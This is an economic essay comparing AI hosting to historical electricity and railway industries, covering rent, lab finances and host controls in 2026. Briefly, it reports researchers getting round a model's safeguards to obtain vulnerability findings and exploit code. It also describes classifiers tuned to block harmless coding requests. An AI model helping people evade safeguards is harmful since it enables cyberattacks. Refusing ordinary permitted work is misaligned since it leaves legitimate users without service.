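Businesses that buy AI have a similar bargaining position if they can keep their own chips busy with an open-weight model. A person who sends a few questions a day cannot plausibly threaten to buy a data-centre chip, but can switch to another company's chatbot in a few minutes. Few electricity customers in 1910 could switch suppliers, because there was usually only one set of wires in the street.

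### Lower prices and fewer owners

Thomas Edison's first central station, at Pearl Street in New York, charged its 59 customers about 24 cents a kilowatt-hour in 1882. American homes paid a little under 17 cents at the start of the twentieth century and 5.6 cents in 1932. Prices in general rose over that period, so the price of electricity fell even more relative to other things. The share of homes using electricity rose from 8% in 1907 to 67% by 1932.

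Farms were left out of most of this. In 1932, more than 80% of urban homes had electricity but only 11% of farm homes did, because companies had to put up a lot of wire to reach a few farms. The federal government began financing rural cooperatives in the mid-1930s, and by 1941, 35% of farm homes had electricity.

The number of owners shrank as the number of customers grew. By the late 1920s, 16 holding companies controlled more than 75% of American electricity generation. A holding company owns controlling shares in other companies, which may control others the same way. If just over half the shares is enough for control at each level, an investor at the top of three levels can control a power company with about an eighth of its share capital.

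Turbine economics explains only part of this concentration. Merging neighbouring systems gives a turbine more customers and a better load factor, while owning utilities in two cities with no power line between them does not. A large group could perhaps borrow or buy equipment more cheaply, but much of the concentration at the top came from finance.

Governments responded slowly. Massachusetts created a commission to oversee electricity companies in 1887, but no other state followed until 1907. By 1915, 33 states had one. The commissions set rates within their own states, but the holding companies operated across state lines. The collapse of Insull's group in 1932 wiped out more than $2 billion of investors' money, close to $50 billion today, according to Kshirsagar's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 then put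 such companies under the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets.

Consumers gained a great deal while ownership became concentrated, but the concentration didn't necessarily cause the gain. Better turbines would have cut costs under many arrangements, and competition from isolated plants held down what large customers paid. Mergers between neighbouring utilities probably helped, because big turbines need big markets. The case that the layers of holding companies above them helped is much weaker. The price of AI has also been falling, which is good for users but doesn't resolve concerns about who owns it.

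### Where the factories' gains came from

Cheaper power was a small part of what manufacturers gained from electricity. Devine puts the cost of fuel for generation, or of purchased electricity, at between 0.5% and 3% of the cost of making a product, so even free power would barely have reduced a factory's total costs.

The larger gain came from rearranging the factory. Under the old system, machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts, regardless of where they were needed. All the shafts turned from morning to night even if most machines were idle, and turning them took between a third and three-quarters of the engine's power. At first, manufacturers just replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts.

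In the 1890s some factories began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. Others gave each machine its own motor, which became the most common arrangement after the First World War. Manufacturers could then place machines in the order of the work. Without belts overhead, they had room for better lighting and for travelling cranes that carried heavy parts. A breakdown stopped one machine instead of a whole floor. The Government Printing Office made room for forty more presses in the same building.

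F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports in 1901 and found that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. A rise of 25% cuts the labour and machinery cost of each item by a fifth, which saves far more than free power would. Crocker's figures came from early adopters who were keen to report their results at engineering meetings, so the average factory probably gained less.

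The economic historian Paul David argued in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that American factories took 30 to 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because they first had to redesign how they worked. National figures fit this delay, with manufacturing output per hour growing by 1.3% a year before 1919 and 3.1% a year afterwards. Not all of the increase came from motors, since large companies were also adopting new management methods.

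The factories kept most of the gain, though the utilities supplied the power that made it possible. If power made up 3% of a factory's costs and rearranging the machines saved 10%, a supplier with no competition could have charged more than four times as much for its power and left the factory no worse off than before. Utilities couldn't do this partly because a manufacturer facing that price would have bought a generator. Kshirsagar, a lawyer who directs a technology policy clinic at Princeton, adds that utilities sold kilowatt-hours rather than taking a share of what factories produced, and that regulators eventually limited their rates. The utilities also saw only how much electricity a factory used, and knew too little about manufacturing to compete with it.

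Kshirsagar doubts that these limits apply to AI. A provider can see from customers' requests which applications are succeeding, and the largest providers already sell software that competes with their customers' products. He also thinks customers depend on AI more deeply than on ordinary cloud computing. Netflix ran its own programs on Amazon's servers, but a company that builds on a hosted model rents the part that does the reasoning.

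The factory owned its electric motors and the knowledge of how to arrange machines around them, and electricity from a new supplier would have turned the same motors in the same way. A business that reorganises around a hosted model also owns its new way of working, but it may have to adapt if the provider withdraws the model or changes how it behaves.

### Carr's comparison and the 2010 reply

Carr's book *The Big Switch* (2008) predicted that companies would stop running their own computers, just as he thought they had stopped running their own generators. He argued that electricity and computing are both general-purpose technologies, which people can use to build many different applications, and that suppliers displace private owners once they can provide such a technology centrally. Carr accepted that this might take decades, but he thought that eventually "the savings offered by utilities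 become too compelling to resist".

Brynjolfsson, Hofmann and Jordan (2010), in *Cloud Computing and Electricity*, agreed that large data centres save money. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre but only about 140 in a medium-sized one, and pooled machines spend less time idle. But they thought the comparison with electricity would mislead managers, for reasons that now apply to AI models to varying degrees.

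Electricity became centralised while its technology was changing quickly. Neufeld's notes record that the largest available generator grew by 24.6% a year between 1879 and 1903, doubling in size about every three years, and by 11.2% a year between 1904 and 1929. Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that electricity generation changes over decades or centuries, while computing power grows so fast that companies always need skilled people to manage it. Their description of electricity fits the mature industry better than the one that replaced isolated plants.

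Rapid change probably strengthens the case for hosted AI, because a large provider can replace its chips more often than a small owner can. It also makes the provider's position less secure, since its best model may be out of date within months, whereas no utility had to rebuild its power station that often to keep its customers.

**Computing services are not uniform.** Any supplier's electricity will run a motor, and in the 1890s the rotary converter let companies connect different kinds of generating system. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no equivalent for cloud computing and did not expect one soon. AI now has something similar, because developers can switch between companies' models through OpenRouter or move from one host of an open-weight model to another. Tokens from two hosts of the same model are nearly interchangeable if both run it at full quality.

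Businesses pay more for closed models, which suggests that tokens from different models are not interchangeable. The objection therefore holds for the frontier models at the centre of the argument about ownership, but much less for the cheaper models that do routine work.

Regulation long ago protected electricity customers who could not easily leave their supplier, and later reforms separated generation from transmission so that suppliers could compete. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argued that cloud customers had no similar protection, because a company cannot easily move its data and programs to another provider. The market shares of the leading AI companies have changed rapidly, which is evidence against strong lock-in so far. Lock-in may grow as AI agents store more about each customer's habits and connect to more of its systems.

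The other objections mostly matter less for AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that some business databases lose consistency when spread across many machines, but a provider can send separate AI requests to separate machines without this problem. They also warned that distant data centres respond slowly. The delay matters little for a chatbot but may be too long for a robot or a car.

Security is the exception, because a model's host may receive a company's contracts, medical records or unpublished designs, which an electricity supplier does not need. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expected firms to keep some computing in-house for reliability, strategic advantage or a clearer view of costs, just as many enterprises still generated their own electricity or steam.

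Their best example was Intel, which was reducing more than 100 data centres to about ten. Most of its servers did engineering work and were busy 90% of the time, so Intel had little to gain from an outside supplier. In the electrical terms of 1910, its data centres were like an isolated plant with an excellent load factor. Large firms with steady work are still the most likely to run their own AI models, and the history of electricity gives no reason to expect all of them to stop.

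### What happened when the railways went bust

Railways are a clearer example than Insull's collapse in electricity of how a bust can concentrate an industry. Fortune (2026) counts three booms and busts in American railway construction between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, nearly 5% of the country's output. Railways borrowed heavily to build, and competing companies often laid track to the same places. They still owed interest when traffic fell short of expectations.

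After the financial panic of 1893, courts put many companies under receivers, managers who keep bankrupt businesses running. That December, the business journal Bradstreet's reported that receivers held railways with 24% of the country's mileage. Nearly 200 railways failed, and by 1895 a third of the mileage was in bankruptcy, according to an encyclopaedia article, *The Railroads*. The trains mostly kept running, but the owners changed. The banker J. P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines into the Southern Railway. By 1906, seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the country's 228,000 miles of track.

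In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (November 2026), Wheeler warns that an AI bust like that of the railways could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railway precedent suggests that a crash would mostly ruin the companies that had borrowed the most, rather than weaken the largest ones as many people expect.

Many AI companies borrow money, and Anthropic's huge leases commit it to payments much as debt would. The large technology companies are financially stronger because their older businesses make big profits. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that the transcontinental railways relied on government loans and land grants from the start, while rich private companies are paying for most of the AI buildout. A company with cash could buy a failing rival quickly.

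The strong companies are also stretching their finances. West (2026) told a US Senate committee in June that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to make about $700 billion in capital investments this year. That is a little over 2% of American output, less than half of the railways' peak share, though part of the money goes to sites abroad. West also cited a Morgan Stanley projection that large technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion by 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. Investors and lenders would have to supply the rest, so a bust could hurt some of the companies that Wheeler expects to gain from it.

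The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, takes a kinder view of large firms buying small ones. Its *In AI, bigger firms mean faster progress* argues that start-ups work harder on new ideas when they hope a large platform will buy them, and that regulators should not presume that big firms threaten innovation. This argument is good in normal times but weaker in a bust, because an owner who has to sell gets a poor price, and that prospect does little to encourage anyone to start a company.

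Railways and power stations also remained useful after their investors lost money. Track laid in the 1880s was still in use in the 1920s, and the power stations of the 1920s lasted forty or fifty years. Kshirsagar estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years, and doubts that a bust would leave newcomers much cheap equipment. He thinks that only Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta could afford to keep replacing their chips, and that a crash would leave them stronger.

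One to three years may be too short an estimate of a chip's useful life. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022, and it could still serve a medium-sized open-weight model cheaply in April 2026. An old chip bought at a bankruptcy sale could be cheap enough to make up for its higher running costs, at least for undemanding work. Data-centre buildings and their power connections should last much longer than the chips.

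Open-weight models would also survive the companies that made them, since a bankruptcy receiver cannot take back files that people have already downloaded. Kshirsagar suggests that these models and the research behind them could remain useful after an AI bust, as railway track and power stations did after earlier busts. But someone would still have to pay to train better models.

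## How an owner of hosted models could charge rent, and whether anyone does

A factory owner in 1910 could compare the electricity company's price with the cost of running a generator. Most people who pay for hosted AI have no such fallback, and no commission sets the price, so keeping it down depends on competition between models. An AI company's profit can combine three kinds of income with different causes, and only one is evidence that owners are collecting rent.

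A normal return on capital is what investors could have earned from something equally risky. If they spend $2 billion on a model and could have earned 15% elsewhere, a profit of $300 million a year is just enough to justify the investment. A temporary profit comes from having a better product than rivals, and it shrinks as they catch up. Rent from control lasts even after rivals can match the product, because the owner holds something that rivals or customers cannot get elsewhere, such as scarce chips, a legal right or years of a customer's stored data.

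Companies report one profit figure that combines all three. They can be separated by seeing what happens to prices when a good rival enters the market.

### How a rival limits the price

Suppose a company uses AI to check contracts. Each check by model A saves it $10 of staff time. Model B makes a few more mistakes, so each check saves $9. The company stays with A only if

pA ≤ pB + (vA − vB) + s

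Here pA and pB are the prices of a check, and vA and vB are what a check is worth to the customer. The last term, s, is the cost of switching from A to B, spread over all the checks the customer expects to make.

Each model costs 50 cents a check to run. If several hosts offer model B and compete its price down to 50 cents, and switching is free, A's owner can charge at most $1.50, although the check is worth $10. The table assumes that A's owner needs another 40 cents a check to recover the cost of training and pay investors a normal return.

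| Situation | Most that A's owner can charge | Left over after all costs and a normal return |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | $10.00 | $9.10 |
| Rival worth $9, free switching | $1.50 | $0.60 |
| Rival worth $9, switching costs $2 a check | $3.50 | $2.60 |
| Equally good rival, free switching | $0.50 | −$0.40 |

The 60 cents is a temporary profit that disappears once B is as good as A. When switching is expensive, $2 of the $2.60 is rent from control, because the owner could keep charging it even if B caught up. In the last row, the owner covers the cost of running the model but never recovers the cost of training it.

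B's low price is realistic only if someone else paid to train it, as with an open-weight model. If B's seller must also recover 40 cents a check in training costs, B's price cannot stay below 90 cents for long. A's owner could then charge 40 cents more wherever there is a rival, and would break even in the last row.

Better quality probably explains much of the premium that businesses pay for closed models over open ones, but some of it may reflect habit, trust in a known supplier or the cost of switching. The price figures alone aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributes.

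Competition between the leading labs is easier to see. OpenAI regained momentum in 2026 with new models and "aggressive price cuts" while Anthropic's growth slowed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). A company that could collect rent from captive customers would have less reason to cut prices.

### Why an extra user costs more than it used to

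Earlier internet companies could serve more users at almost no extra cost. Once Facebook had built its software and data centres, for example, it could offer its service free and sell advertising, and no rival could undercut it on price. In January 2025 the analyst Doug O'Laughlin declared this era over, because reasoning models use so much computing that each additional answer costs a significant amount.

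In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, Ben Thompson agrees that AI is different, but for a different reason. The electricity an AI chip uses costs much less than the chip, so nobody leaves a chip idle to save power. The main cost of using a chip is the opportunity cost, which is whatever else the owner could have done with it.

An H100 running at full power uses about 7 cents of electricity an hour, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. If a business would pay $10 for the tokens the chip can produce in that hour, an owner who uses the hour to serve free users instead loses $10 of sales. A social network rarely has to choose between users in this way, because one person's scrolling doesn't displace anyone else's.

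This difference makes it harder for one AI company to take the whole market by giving its product away. A lab with a very popular model runs short of chips, and the customers it cannot serve go to its rivals. Scarcity can also hurt customers, since the lab can reserve its chips for those who pay most, and chip owners can charge the lab more.

Thompson thinks Meta is in an unusual position because it has no cloud customers competing for its chips and already earns advertising money from its users. It can afford to offer consumers free AI, and it would gain from publishing its model's weights, which would lower the prices OpenAI and Anthropic could charge. He thinks the shortage will end only when models are good enough for most purposes and there is enough computing to meet demand, which seems to him further away than ever. If it does end, AI will look more like search or social media, where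 power lies with the company that has the customers.

### Six ways to collect rent

A large margin over the cost of running a model is the easiest of these to document. DeepSeek calculated that if it had billed every token at full price on one day in February 2025, its profit would have been 545% of its chip costs, or about 84% of revenue. Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a similar figure for Anthropic. But Anthropic spent $5.6 billion of its $11.6 billion revenue on computing in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Fortune, 2026). The 85% margin must therefore leave out much of its computing, most likely training. Anthropic has to pay for training out of its margin on serving models, so it could have an 85% margin and still earn no rent.

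An owner could also charge each customer according to how badly it needs the model, much as Neufeld argues that utilities did with the demand charge. Anthropic came close to this when it gave only selected companies access to its Mythos model, saying that the model's skill at finding software vulnerabilities made a general release dangerous. Thompson accepts that the danger is real but points out that the selected companies could also pay well and that a wide release would have strained Anthropic's supply of chips. Restricting access also kept the model away from rivals who might have copied its abilities. There is no documented case of a lab charging one firm more than a similar firm for the same tokens because the first had fewer alternatives, though private contracts would make such a case hard to detect.

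The third way is to enter the customers' markets. Christian Catalini, a research scientist at MIT, reports that the labs are expanding into finance, health, law, design and accounting, and so competing with some of the companies that buy their models. A lab that sells contract-checking software pays 50 cents to run each check, while an independent software maker pays the lab $1.50. But the lab gives up $1 of profit on each check it runs for itself instead of selling to the software maker, which reduces its advantage. The lab gains most if it can use its control of the model to drive the independent firm out and then raise the price of the software.

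Catalini describes a railway that tried something similar and failed. In the 1870s the Pennsylvania Railroad carried most of its oil traffic for John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil. When a carrier affiliated with the railway went into oil refining, Rockefeller demanded that it withdraw and then moved his freight to rival lines. The railway cut its rates so far that it sometimes paid shippers more in rebates than the freight cost. After a strike in 1877 drained the railway's funds, Standard Oil bought the affiliate's assets. Within months Standard was collecting 20 cents a barrel from the railway, even on oil it carried for Standard's competitors. Rockefeller could do this because other railways served the same oilfields. An AI customer has the same defence if it can move its work to another model, and Catalini expects open-weight models to make that possible.

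An owner can favour its own products when computing capacity is scarce. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that the company gives new GPUs first to its own applications, such as its Copilot assistants, and its own research. Azure, its cloud business, gets the rest. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the GPUs that came into service over two quarters. Chief executive Satya Nadella explained that Microsoft's own products have higher margins and keep customers for longer.

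Azure's customers were therefore competing for chips with Microsoft's own products. That gives Microsoft power over them, but any owner of a scarce machine would want to use it where it earns most. Rent from control would be a better explanation if Microsoft had turned away customers willing to pay more than its own products earned from the same chips, and nothing Hood said suggests that it did.

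Labs can use contract terms to slow rivals down, most obviously by restricting distillation. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking its terms with more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A ban on distillation protects the money Anthropic spent on training, as a patent protects the cost of an invention. By hindering rivals from catching up, it can also make a temporary profit last longer. Thompson adds that weaker open models would leave other companies with less use for AI chips, so the labs could rent those chips more cheaply. So far the terms have not kept rivals away, given how many exchanges got through.

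The last way is to take a share of other companies' sales, as Apple does with iPhone apps. In the best-documented case, a lab pays the fee. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, reported in 2025 that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which would have been about $2.6 billion on that year's sales. Microsoft had also invested in OpenAI and sold it computing at a large discount, so part of this is an ordinary return on its investment. In September 2025, OpenAI began charging merchants a small fee on purchases completed inside ChatGPT. There is no documented case of a lab taking a percentage of what software makers earn from products built on its models.

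### Rentiers, feudal lords or capitalists

The economic geographer Brett Christophers developed his theory of the rentier from the British economy. He defines rent as income from owning or controlling scarce assets "under conditions of limited or no competition", as quoted in Moreno Zacares's *Euphoria of the Rentier*. These assets can be land, buildings or legal rights such as intellectual property. In a passage reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Rentier Capitalism*, Christophers says rentier capitalism is about "having" rather than "doing". A reviewer in the Dublin Review of Books found his account of British rent-seeking compelling but was less persuaded that rent-seeking is the central force in modern capitalism.

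Secret model weights easily fit the first half of Christophers's definition of rent, since a lab controls them and earns money from them. The second half, limited competition, is harder to meet when a lab has several good competitors. If he is right about AI, the labs should be earning large profits from assets they no longer need to spend much on.

Yanis Varoufakis, an economist and former Greek finance minister, believes that something worse than capitalism has arrived. *A new feudalism?* (Vistesen, 2024) summarises his argument that platforms, algorithms and data form a new kind of "cloud capital", whose owners monopolise digital infrastructure and collect rent from everyone who needs it. In his account, Amazon and Google come to resemble feudal lords, controlling access to the market and taking a share of what others produce there.

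The argument relies on network effects, which are much weaker in AI models, so it applies better to the cloud companies that rent out the machines. In that case the labs pay rent themselves, and their accounts should show large, practically unavoidable payments to the cloud companies.

Evgeny Morozov, a writer on technology and politics, attacked this way of thinking in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022). He questioned whether companies such as Google and Amazon are rentiers at all, and whether Uber collects a toll or sells transport. *Scouting Capital's Frontiers*, by the French economist Durand, restates his argument that if the big technology companies lived on tribute, they would have no reason to spend tens of billions on research. Morozov has since extended the argument to AI. Meta, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon planned to spend $320 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and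 they were fighting price wars. He compares their cloud services to the industrial machinery that Siemens sells, since other companies buy them to produce their own goods.

Morozov's theory implies heavy spending, falling prices and profits that depend on new products. Durand, in *Where Is Digital Technology Taking Us*, concedes that each of Morozov's points seems reasonable at first glance but does not accept the conclusion. Heavy investment leaves the question partly open, because a company can also invest to gain control. A railway company that spends a fortune building through the only mountain pass is behaving like a capitalist, and it can charge rent once the line opens.

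Rent can also come from political influence. Jacobin's *How Big Tech Became Part of the State* (2025) describes two opposing views, one that technology companies have shaped regulation to extract rents, and the other that the Republican Party has tamed them and made them pay tribute. Catalini worries about the first possibility because he thinks strict AI rules, which only the largest labs could afford to follow, might give those labs the lasting protection that the technology doesn't.

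### The accounts for 2026

The labs' results come from investor documents and Anthropic's share-sale filing, and the other figures come from the companies' annual accounts. The last two rows cover storage, websites and other cloud services as well as AI.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Operating profit or loss | As a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July to September 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −109% |
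| Anthropic | April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $1.0 billion | 8% |
| Anthropic | July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion | −$0.6 billion | −3% |
| Nvidia | Year to January 2026 | $216 billion | $130 billion | 60% |
| Amazon's cloud division | 2025 | $129 billion | $46 billion | 35% |
| Google's cloud division | 2025 | $59 billion | $14 billion | 24% |

OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar it took in, compared with about $1.50 in the previous quarter, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026), which draws on documents seen by The Wall Street Journal. This adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese financial news report. With that pay included, the loss was about $13.5 billion.

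Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was about $80 billion, but nearly all of it came from convertible notes, which are debt that converts into shares and becomes a larger liability on paper as the company's value rises. Tully reports that the business itself produced about $3.45 billion of spare cash in those six months. Dina puts Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter at 15%, whereas the table shows a small loss. Anthropic also counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them, so the table overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's.

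Anthropic earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, including training, in early 2025 and $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). One would expect this kind of improvement from a company spreading its fixed costs over more customers. But its best operating margin so far is only 8% without adjustments.

Christophers's theory doesn't fit the labs well. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models that are six months old or less, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). A landlord can collect rent from the same building for decades, but Anthropic has to replace most of what it sells about twice a year. The labs spend heavily, cut prices and depend on new products, as Morozov would expect.

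The suppliers are better candidates for charging rent. Cape Fear Advisors reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft close to half of its $34 billion of costs in 2025. OpenAI's revenue that year was $13.07 billion, so it paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. The relationship resembles that of Varoufakis's tenant and lord, except that the money bought computing that was expensive for Microsoft to provide. The payments were rent only to the extent that Microsoft charged more than competing cloud companies would have, and Microsoft originally gave OpenAI a discount.

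Anthropic's third-quarter accounts contain the clearest sign of a rent on scarcity. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company blamed its loss mainly on $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations and $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice. Anthropic said this computing cost "significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts. If long contracts would have cost half as much, as an illustration, Anthropic would have saved $2.5 billion and made an operating profit of about $1.9 billion. The owners of the computers received that extra money because computing was in short supply.

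Part of the premium is fair payment for flexibility. An owner who rents chips out for a few months risks having them stand idle afterwards, while a customer who signs for several years takes on that risk. Anthropic has accepted much of it through commitments of about $895 billion, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Tully found that about 70% of the value of seven large contracts could not be cancelled. Kahn has pointed out that Anthropic's customers, unlike Anthropic itself, are free to leave.

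The evidence of rent is strongest for Nvidia, which supplies most of the world's AI accelerators and has kept more than half its revenue as operating profit for three financial years in a row. But its profit may also reflect the quality of its chips, and a temporary profit can last for years in an industry where a new factory takes years to build. Google's own chips give customers some alternative, and Anthropic has arranged to use a large number of them. If those chips become nearly as good as Nvidia's and Nvidia's margin barely moves, control will be the better explanation for its profit.

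The cloud companies' profits are lower and less certain. They spread the cost of their AI chips over about five or six years. If the chips become useless much sooner, as Kshirsagar expects, the companies are reporting too much profit now and will have to report less later. Owning scarce computers doesn't guarantee an easy income either. The AI Now Institute noted in 2025 that CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia's chips, had heavy debts and got almost all its business from a few large technology companies.

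### Whether today's losses buy tomorrow's rent

OpenAI cannot be collecting much rent overall while it loses more than a dollar for every dollar it earns. Its investors are paying for part of what its customers get. The AI Now Institute argues that such losses are misleading, because the largest technology companies can afford to lose money until the market settles and will gain whatever happens. It says they control the supply if computing stays scarce, and can serve more customers at a lower cost if models become more efficient.

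This argument is stronger for Google and Microsoft, which have other profitable businesses, than for OpenAI, which needs outside investors. It also leaves out ways the cloud companies could lose. Efficient models might run on customers' own machines, and too many new data centres would bring down the price of renting chips.

Losses are also normal in a business that spends on its next product while it sells the last one. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion training a model that brings in $3 billion the following year and costs $500 million to run. The model makes a profit of $500 million. If the lab spends $6 billion that year on the next model, it reports a loss of $3.5 billion. A growing lab can therefore lose money every year even though each model is profitable, and nobody can tell from the total loss whether the lab is trying to gain a future monopoly or just growing.

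The price investors pay for a model company doesn't show whether it can charge rent. OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026, according to The Straits Times. An investor who wants 10% a year needs the company eventually to earn $125 billion a year, assuming no growth after that. It could do this with a 50% margin on $250 billion of sales, which would suggest considerable power over customers, or with a 10% margin on $1.25 trillion of sales, which would suggest a very large but ordinary business. In September 2026 its sales were running at about $50 billion a year.

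A better test is whether a lab can raise the price of an old model after cheaper models have matched it. If it can, its customers must be staying for some reason other than quality. OpenAI's recent record suggests it lacks this kind of pricing power, because its losses shrank relative to revenue while it was cutting prices. That improvement must have come from higher sales or lower costs.

Customers' reactions to a disappointing product also help show whether they are locked in. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but by 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and partly to a strong new OpenAI model. Customers who were locked in would have reacted less. But Anthropic was still growing very fast, and its existing customers were spending about nine times as much as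 a year earlier. They may like the product, or they may be building so much around it that leaving will be expensive later.

Railways give some reason to doubt that the builders of infrastructure keep most of the gains. Catalini cites estimates that American railways earned their owners a return of only 3.5% in 1890, while the return to society was 48%. He thinks the labs will probably hold the market for frontier models for some time, but that chips and data centres will become less scarce because high prices encourage people to build more. If he is right about chips, the premium that Anthropic pays for short-term access to them should shrink as data centres open. If the premium persists while chips stand idle, their owners will be holding back supply to keep the price up.

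## What a model's host can control

A company can have a great deal of power over its customers even when competition stops it from raising prices. An electricity supplier can disconnect a factory, but it cannot read the factory's plans, refuse power for one product or change how the motors behave. The host of an AI model can read its customers' requests, refuse some of them and change how the model answers, because it receives every request and runs the model.

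### Reading and refusing requests

Encryption protects a request on its way to the data centre, but the host normally decrypts it to run the model and can then keep a copy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get round the model's safeguards. The company admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the policy "carries real costs for us with customers".

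OpenAI checks answers as well as questions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes classifiers, small programs that examine what the model writes about hacking and biology as it writes. In higher-risk cases, the system may pause the answer while a larger model reads the whole conversation, and it withholds the answer if that model finds a violation. OpenAI may then look through the customer's other conversations to tell a persistent attacker from a security engineer doing ordinary work.

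Customers can remove names and secrets before sending text, and large customers can negotiate limits on what the host keeps. OpenAI is also working with businesses on safety controls that the customer would operate. But unless the model runs on a machine the customer controls, the customer usually has to trust what the host says about what happens to the text.

Hosts refuse many harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably benign, and that it made this "safety margin" much larger for Fable than for any earlier model. Suppose 100 of every million requests are dangerous, and a classifier stops 99% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the rest. Of a million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones. A looser setting would block fewer harmless requests but let more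 dangerous ones through.

If the classifier blocks a request, the customer can reword it, apply for a less restricted version or use another company's model. Rewording also helps attackers, so hosts keep retraining their classifiers.

### Changing and retiring a model

Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable in June. It flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than the old one did, and the system sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, after telling the user. A software company that built its product on Fable could therefore get worse results without changing anything.

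A host can also use such controls to protect its business. According to the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), at launch Fable 5 automatically slowed down when users repeatedly tried to distil it into a "student model". Anthropic has often warned that Chinese labs extract its models' abilities this way, so the commercial motive is hard to separate from the security one.

Customers can run the same test questions every week to detect changes, and can write protections into their contracts. The law firm Spencer Fane, in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), advises them to settle in advance whether new government-demanded safeguards that block more legitimate work count as a material change in the service.

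When a host retires a model, it stops running the old weights, and customers have no copy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers within days because many people complained. A single business with a product tuned to an old model has much less influence and can usually get at most early notice and help moving to a new one. Little-used models tie up chips, which gives hosts an ordinary reason to retire them.

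### Choosing who may buy

In June, Anthropic made two products from one model. It offered Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. A security firm outside the programme could apply to join, wait, or buy from one of Anthropic's rivals, but meanwhile it might have to protect its clients with a weaker tool than its competitors had.

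A host can easily cut off a customer by refusing requests from that account. Cutting off a country is harder, because the host can block connections from abroad but rarely knows the nationality of the person typing. For that reason, an order about foreigners led to a worldwide shutdown.

### The June 2026 withdrawal

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on advanced AI and cybersecurity, asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this review as voluntary, and the order stated that it did not create any mandatory licensing.

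Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later, on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon got round Fable's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. After the government learned of their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

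According to Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not reliably check nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the exploit.

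Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but others supported it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong, both before and after the changes.

The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release.

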